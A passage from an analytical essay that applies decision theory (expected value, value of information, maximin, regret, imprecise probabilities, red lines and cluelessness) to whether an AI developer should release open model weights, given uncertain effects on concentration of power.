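The rest of this section uses one set of illustrative numbers: B = 2, M = 5, R = 5 and C = 1,000. If release had no effect on concentration of power, it would be worth 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. To make up for this, it would have to reduce the probability of concentration by:

(M + R − B) ÷ C = 8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8 percentage points

That is a large reduction, because if the chance of permanent rule through a coup is about 3 per cent, the illustrative figure based on Davidson's guess, release would have to remove about a quarter of that danger. Releasing one more model that trails the leaders by four months probably wouldn't do that, though a policy covering many releases might. If C were 200, the required cut would be 4 percentage points, which is more than the entire 3 per cent.

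People can calculate the break-even figure without agreeing on F, so they only have to argue about whether the real effect is larger or smaller than 0.8 points.

Suppose an analyst assigns a credence, or degree of confidence, to each of three possible effects. The table shows two sets of credences that reasonable people might hold.

| Effect of release on the probability of concentration | Net value of release | First credences | Second credences |
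|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 2 points | 12 | 50% | 60% |
| No effect | −8 | 30% | 30% |
| Adds 2 points | −28 | 20% | 10% |
| **Expected cut** | | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| **Expected value of release** | | −2 | 2 |

Withholding is better with the first credences, because the expected cut in the probability is below 0.8 points, but release is better with the second, which put the cut above 0.8. If the chance of no effect stays at 30 per cent, release and withholding are equally good when the analyst is 55 per cent confident that release cuts the probability. The evidence about openness and power is far too weak to distinguish 50 per cent from 60.

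### What better evidence would be worth

An analyst with the first credences would withhold the model, for a value of 0. If she could learn the true effect of release before deciding, she would release the model only if doing so reduced the probability of concentration. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it would, in which case release would be worth 12.

Value of perfect information = (0.5 × 12) − 0 = 6

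She should therefore give up to 6 units, in research costs or benefits lost while waiting, to learn the answer. With the second set of credences, she would already expect 2 units from releasing, so perfect information would add only 7.2 − 2 = 5.2.

No real study would be perfect. Suppose a study finds either that release cuts the probability or that it doesn't, and is right 80 per cent of the time whatever the true effect. Acting on its finding would be worth 3.2 at the first credences. If the study were right only 60 per cent of the time, this would fall to 0.4. Below about 57 per cent, the study would be worth nothing, because even a favourable finding would be too weak to change the decision.

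The same method shows which question to study first. Suppose M is equally likely to be 1 or 9, so its average is still 5. Under the first credences, release would be worth 2 if M were 1, so learning the true value of M would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Learning the effect on power would be worth six times as much.

### Rules that do without probabilities

Some decision theorists would object to putting any credences in the table. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses "deep uncertainty", which includes cases where people can list the plausible possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood. Several rules let a person choose without such a ranking.

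The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of release is −28, while withholding is always worth 0, so withholding is the maximin choice.

Regret is the difference between what a person gets and what the best choice would have given them in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, they choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

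| Effect of release on the probability of concentration | Regret from releasing | Regret from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 2 points | 0 | 12 |
| No effect | 8 | 0 |
| Adds 2 points | 28 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | 28 | 12 |

This rule also favours withholding. But the result depends heavily on which possibilities the analyst lists. If she added a fourth, in which release cuts the probability by 5 points, release would be worth 42 in that case, and this would become the largest regret from withholding. The rule would then favour release, however unlikely the new possibility was.

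Maximin has a different problem. Withholding looks risk-free in the example only because the formula sets its value to zero, but a small group might also take lasting control if the developer withholds the model. The next table includes this risk for both choices, with illustrative probabilities.

| Effect of release | Chance of concentration if withheld | Chance if released | Value of withholding | Value of releasing |
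|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 2 points | 6% | 4% | −60 | −48 |
| No effect | 3% | 3% | −30 | −38 |
| Adds 2 points | 1% | 3% | −10 | −38 |

The differences between the two choices are still 12, −8 and −28, so expected value and minimax regret give the same verdicts as before. But the worst value of withholding is now −60, which is lower than releasing's −48, so maximin favours release.

The verdict changes because releasing helps most in the rows where withholding is most likely to lead to concentration. If that likelihood were 3 per cent in every row, withholding would always be worth −30, while releasing could be worth as little as −58, so maximin would again favour withholding.

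Someone might instead apply maximin to the final outcome and ignore its probability. A small group could take lasting control under either policy, with a loss of 1,000 units if the developer had withheld the model and 1,008 if it had released it. Maximin would then favour withholding because of the 8-unit difference, even if release cut the probability of concentration by 50 percentage points. That seems far too much to give up to avoid using probabilities. People who cite the worst case against release should at least also state the worst case under withholding.

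### Choosing what is good enough

Another approach is "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) argues that trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive under severe uncertainty, and recommends robust satisficing instead.

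Mogensen and Thorstad describe how researchers used a related method to compare climate policies. The researchers simulated a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two in 1,611 plausible futures, and looked for policies with low regret across them. They identified conditions in which the combination did better than the tax alone, such as when people could learn about new technologies by adopting them. An analyst could study release the same way, by varying the speed of AI progress, the supply of computing power and the number of attackers.

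Counting futures is difficult because the result depends on how the analyst divides them. Suppose "good enough" means a regret of no more than 10. In the three-row example, releasing and withholding are each good enough in two rows. But in the first row, release could cut the probability by 2 points either through lower prices or through closer rivals. If the analyst splits that row into two, one for each cause, releasing is good enough in three rows out of four and withholding in two, even though nothing about the world has changed.

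Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry, that a measure of robustness may depend on hidden probabilities, though they think proponents may be able to answer it. They also discuss an older rule that uses such weights openly, Starr's domain criterion. It weights every possible set of credences equally and selects the option that is best for the largest share of them. The rule strongly favours withholding here, since release is best for only 18 per cent of the sets. But the equal weighting is itself an assumption about probability, and the sets include those of people who are certain that openness concentrates power.

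### When the credences form a range

A less drastic response to weak evidence is to use a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the range to a committee whose members each have precise credences that fit the evidence. When all the members prefer the same option, the choice is easy. Theorists disagree about how to choose when the members prefer different options.

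Suppose the chance of no effect is still 30 per cent, but the evidence allows any credence between 40 and 65 per cent that release cuts the probability of concentration by 2 percentage points. The expected value of release then ranges from −6 to 4, while withholding is worth 0.

| Rule | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Compare the lowest expected values | Withhold |
| Optimistic | Compare the highest expected values | Release |
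| Hurwicz | Take a weighted average of the lowest and highest | Release if the highest gets more than 60% of the weight |
| Liberal | Allow any option that is best for some member | Either |
| Maximality | Allow any option unless another is better for every member | Either |

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) notes that the cautious, liberal and maximality rules all give the same answer as expected value if the committee has only one member. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows with a small numerical example that the rules can give different answers when the committee has more members.

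The liberal and maximality rules differ only when there are more than two options. Suppose a limited release would have half of every effect of a full release, but administering it would reduce its value by 0.5. Its expected value would range from −3.5 to 1.5. Maximality allows it, because pessimists prefer it to full release and optimists prefer it to withholding. The liberal rule forbids it, because nobody on the committee thinks it is the best option. There might still be a separate, political case for a compromise that nobody thinks is best.

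Mogensen and Thorstad think all these rules give individual committee members too much power. Under the liberal rule, one optimist can make release permissible, however badly everyone else expects it to turn out. The verdicts of the cautious and Hurwicz rules depend only on the most extreme views, not on the moderate ones between them. The cautious rule also shares maximin's problem, because its verdict may change once the analyst counts the danger that power will become concentrated if the model is withheld.

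### For and against a best guess

The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, accepts that the evidence doesn't settle all the probabilities. His advice is still to use expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". The main objection is that a policy can be ideal on a best guess and disastrous on other guesses the evidence allows. In the release example, release is better by an expected 0.4 units on a best guess of 56 per cent, but has an expected loss of 6 on a guess of 40 per cent, which may be equally defensible.

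People also treat known and unknown odds differently. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue." No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences. The Encyclopedia presents imprecise probabilities as one way to make sense of them. It also gives a simpler explanation, that people suspect anyone offering them a bet has an advantage. That suspicion is reasonable when a company with money at stake supplies the estimates for a release decision.

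Defenders of precise probabilities reply that imprecise ones lead to bad choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone with no idea of the odds might refuse each bet in turn, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. A government could make the same mistake by judging a release and a measure to limit its dangers separately, and rejecting both. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, pointed out a gap in the argument, and Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets.

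A person's credences can also be too vague for them to learn from evidence. If someone thinks the chance that openness spreads power could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, ordinary evidence will shift each credence in that range but leave the range itself unchanged. Even good studies would then be useless to them. Anyone who wants more research before a release decision therefore has to rule out some credences first.

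The best reason to use expected value here is that it forces people to state the assumptions their verdict depends on. It is weakest when somebody reports a single number and acts on a small advantage. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the break-even point and the range of credences that fit the evidence. If nearly the whole range falls on one side of the break-even point, the choice of decision rule hardly matters. If the range extends well to both sides, as in the example, more precise arithmetic won't settle the question. In that case, if waiting is likely to bring useful evidence, it makes sense to prefer a choice the developer can reverse.

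The NTIA lists ways for governments to plan under deep uncertainty, including wide participation, repeated review of the values behind a decision, and fixed dates for re-evaluating the plan. These make it easier to correct a policy that turns out badly, but they don't determine whether to release a particular model.

### Red lines

Some developers would use fixed limits instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. It comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Developers can release a green-zone model in full, provided that its risks would stay acceptable even after malicious modification. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release. If a model crosses a red line, for instance in hacking or biology, the developer suspends its release.

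Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, and report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk. The limits can change as defences improve. They describe one staged release, in which Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

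A red line works like a cap on M or R in the formula. If a developer had agreed not to release any model with an R above 4, the example model would stay private even if release cut the probability of concentration by 5 points and so had a net value of 42. A cap may sacrifice a great deal of value, but it prevents a developer from excusing a known danger by claiming a large F. Without a cap, that claim is easy to make because nobody can check it.

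Red lines of this kind don't prevent the opposite mistake of withholding models and thereby concentrating power. Tse and colleagues count the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, but a developer that withholds every model never crosses a red line, however much power it gains. To treat both dangers alike, a framework would also need to limit how much exclusive capability one organisation may hold.

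### When the uncertain quantities move together

In the example, the cost of concentration is 1,000 whatever the effect of release. But release might mostly prevent milder forms of concentration, such as a company's hold over a national government, while helping an established autocrat to make his rule permanent. Suppose C is 800 if release cuts the probability, 1,000 if it has no effect and 1,500 if it adds to it. At the first credences, C still averages 1,000, but the expected benefit from reduced concentration is now:

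(0.5 × 0.02 × 800) − (0.2 × 0.02 × 1,500) = 8 − 6 = 2

The benefit falls from 6 to 2, so the net value of release falls from −2 to −6. If C is instead 1,200 when release helps and 500 when it hurts, its average is still 1,000, but the benefit rises to 10 and the net value to 2, so release becomes the better choice. As with conditional support, multiplying the averages can give the wrong verdict.

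Quantities that the formula adds or subtracts cause less trouble. If release is more dangerous when it spreads power, the expected value stays the same as long as the averages do, but the value of information changes. Suppose R is 8 if release cuts the probability of concentration and 2 otherwise, so it still averages 5. Release would then be worth only 9 in the favourable case, and perfect information would be worth 4.5 instead of 6.

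### Vast losses and future people

Some people would say a C of 1,000 greatly understates the harm of permanently losing freedom. If C were 1 million and nothing else changed, release would only have to lower the probability of concentration by 0.0008 percentage points, or 8 in a million. Someone who was 1 per cent confident that release would lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise expected no effect, would have to support release.

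Nobody can measure effects that small, and an equally weak argument that openness concentrates power would lead to the opposite verdict. When a tiny probability decides the matter, an analyst should at least look equally hard for tiny probabilities on the other side.

One of these is the risk of extinction. Suppose the R of 5 in the example represents an added 0.5-point chance of extinction, which also costs 1,000. Someone who gives more weight to future people would increase both permanent losses. If k is the factor by which they do so, then at the first credences:

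Net value of release = 2 − 5 + k × (6 − 5) = k − 3

When k is 1, this gives the original result of −2. If k is greater than 3, release becomes the better choice, because ordinary benefits and misuse matter less and the expected reduction in concentration (6) is larger than the added extinction risk (5). But if the same person thinks permanent rule by a small group is only half as bad as extinction, the value becomes −3 − 2k, so greater concern for the future makes release look worse.

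People who care equally about future generations can still reach opposite verdicts, depending on which permanent loss they consider worse. Those who give little weight to the future have a small k, so their choice will depend mostly on ordinary misuse and benefits. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) quotes Broome as saying that most philosophers oppose giving later events less weight just because they are later.

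### When nobody knows the sign

Mogensen's own argument is more troubling for anyone who cares about the distant future. He compares donating to a charity that distributes malaria nets with donating to one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets save lives, but they might also increase or reduce the future population, and either change might be good or bad. If those later effects are much larger than the immediate ones, and the evidence supports only imprecise probabilities, some members of the committee will rank the nets first and others the wishes. Under the maximality rule, a donor who wants to do the most good may then choose either.

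Openness raises the same problem. A release may spread power for a few years and then help whoever owns the most computers, and nobody knows what either change would mean in a century. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) discusses the simple reply that we should estimate each option's total value and choose the one with the highest expected value. It quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who thinks this reply may be correct but that something deeper seems to be going on. Mogensen calls the reply naive because it assumes precise probabilities that the evidence doesn't support.

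*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. In the example, setting aside the effect on concentration of power leaves release worth −8, so the developer should withhold the model. If the effect on extinction is equally obscure, setting that aside too leaves an ordinary benefit of 2 and a misuse harm of 5, for a total of −3. This last calculation would favor releasing a model whose ordinary benefit exceeded its harm from misuse, whatever it did to the balance of power.

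Bracketing the effect on power lets people decide based on effects they can observe, but it is justified only if the evidence gives no reason to expect power to become more or less concentrated. That isn't true of every release. When the developer trails the leader, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, there is some reason to expect power to spread, even if nobody can say by how much.
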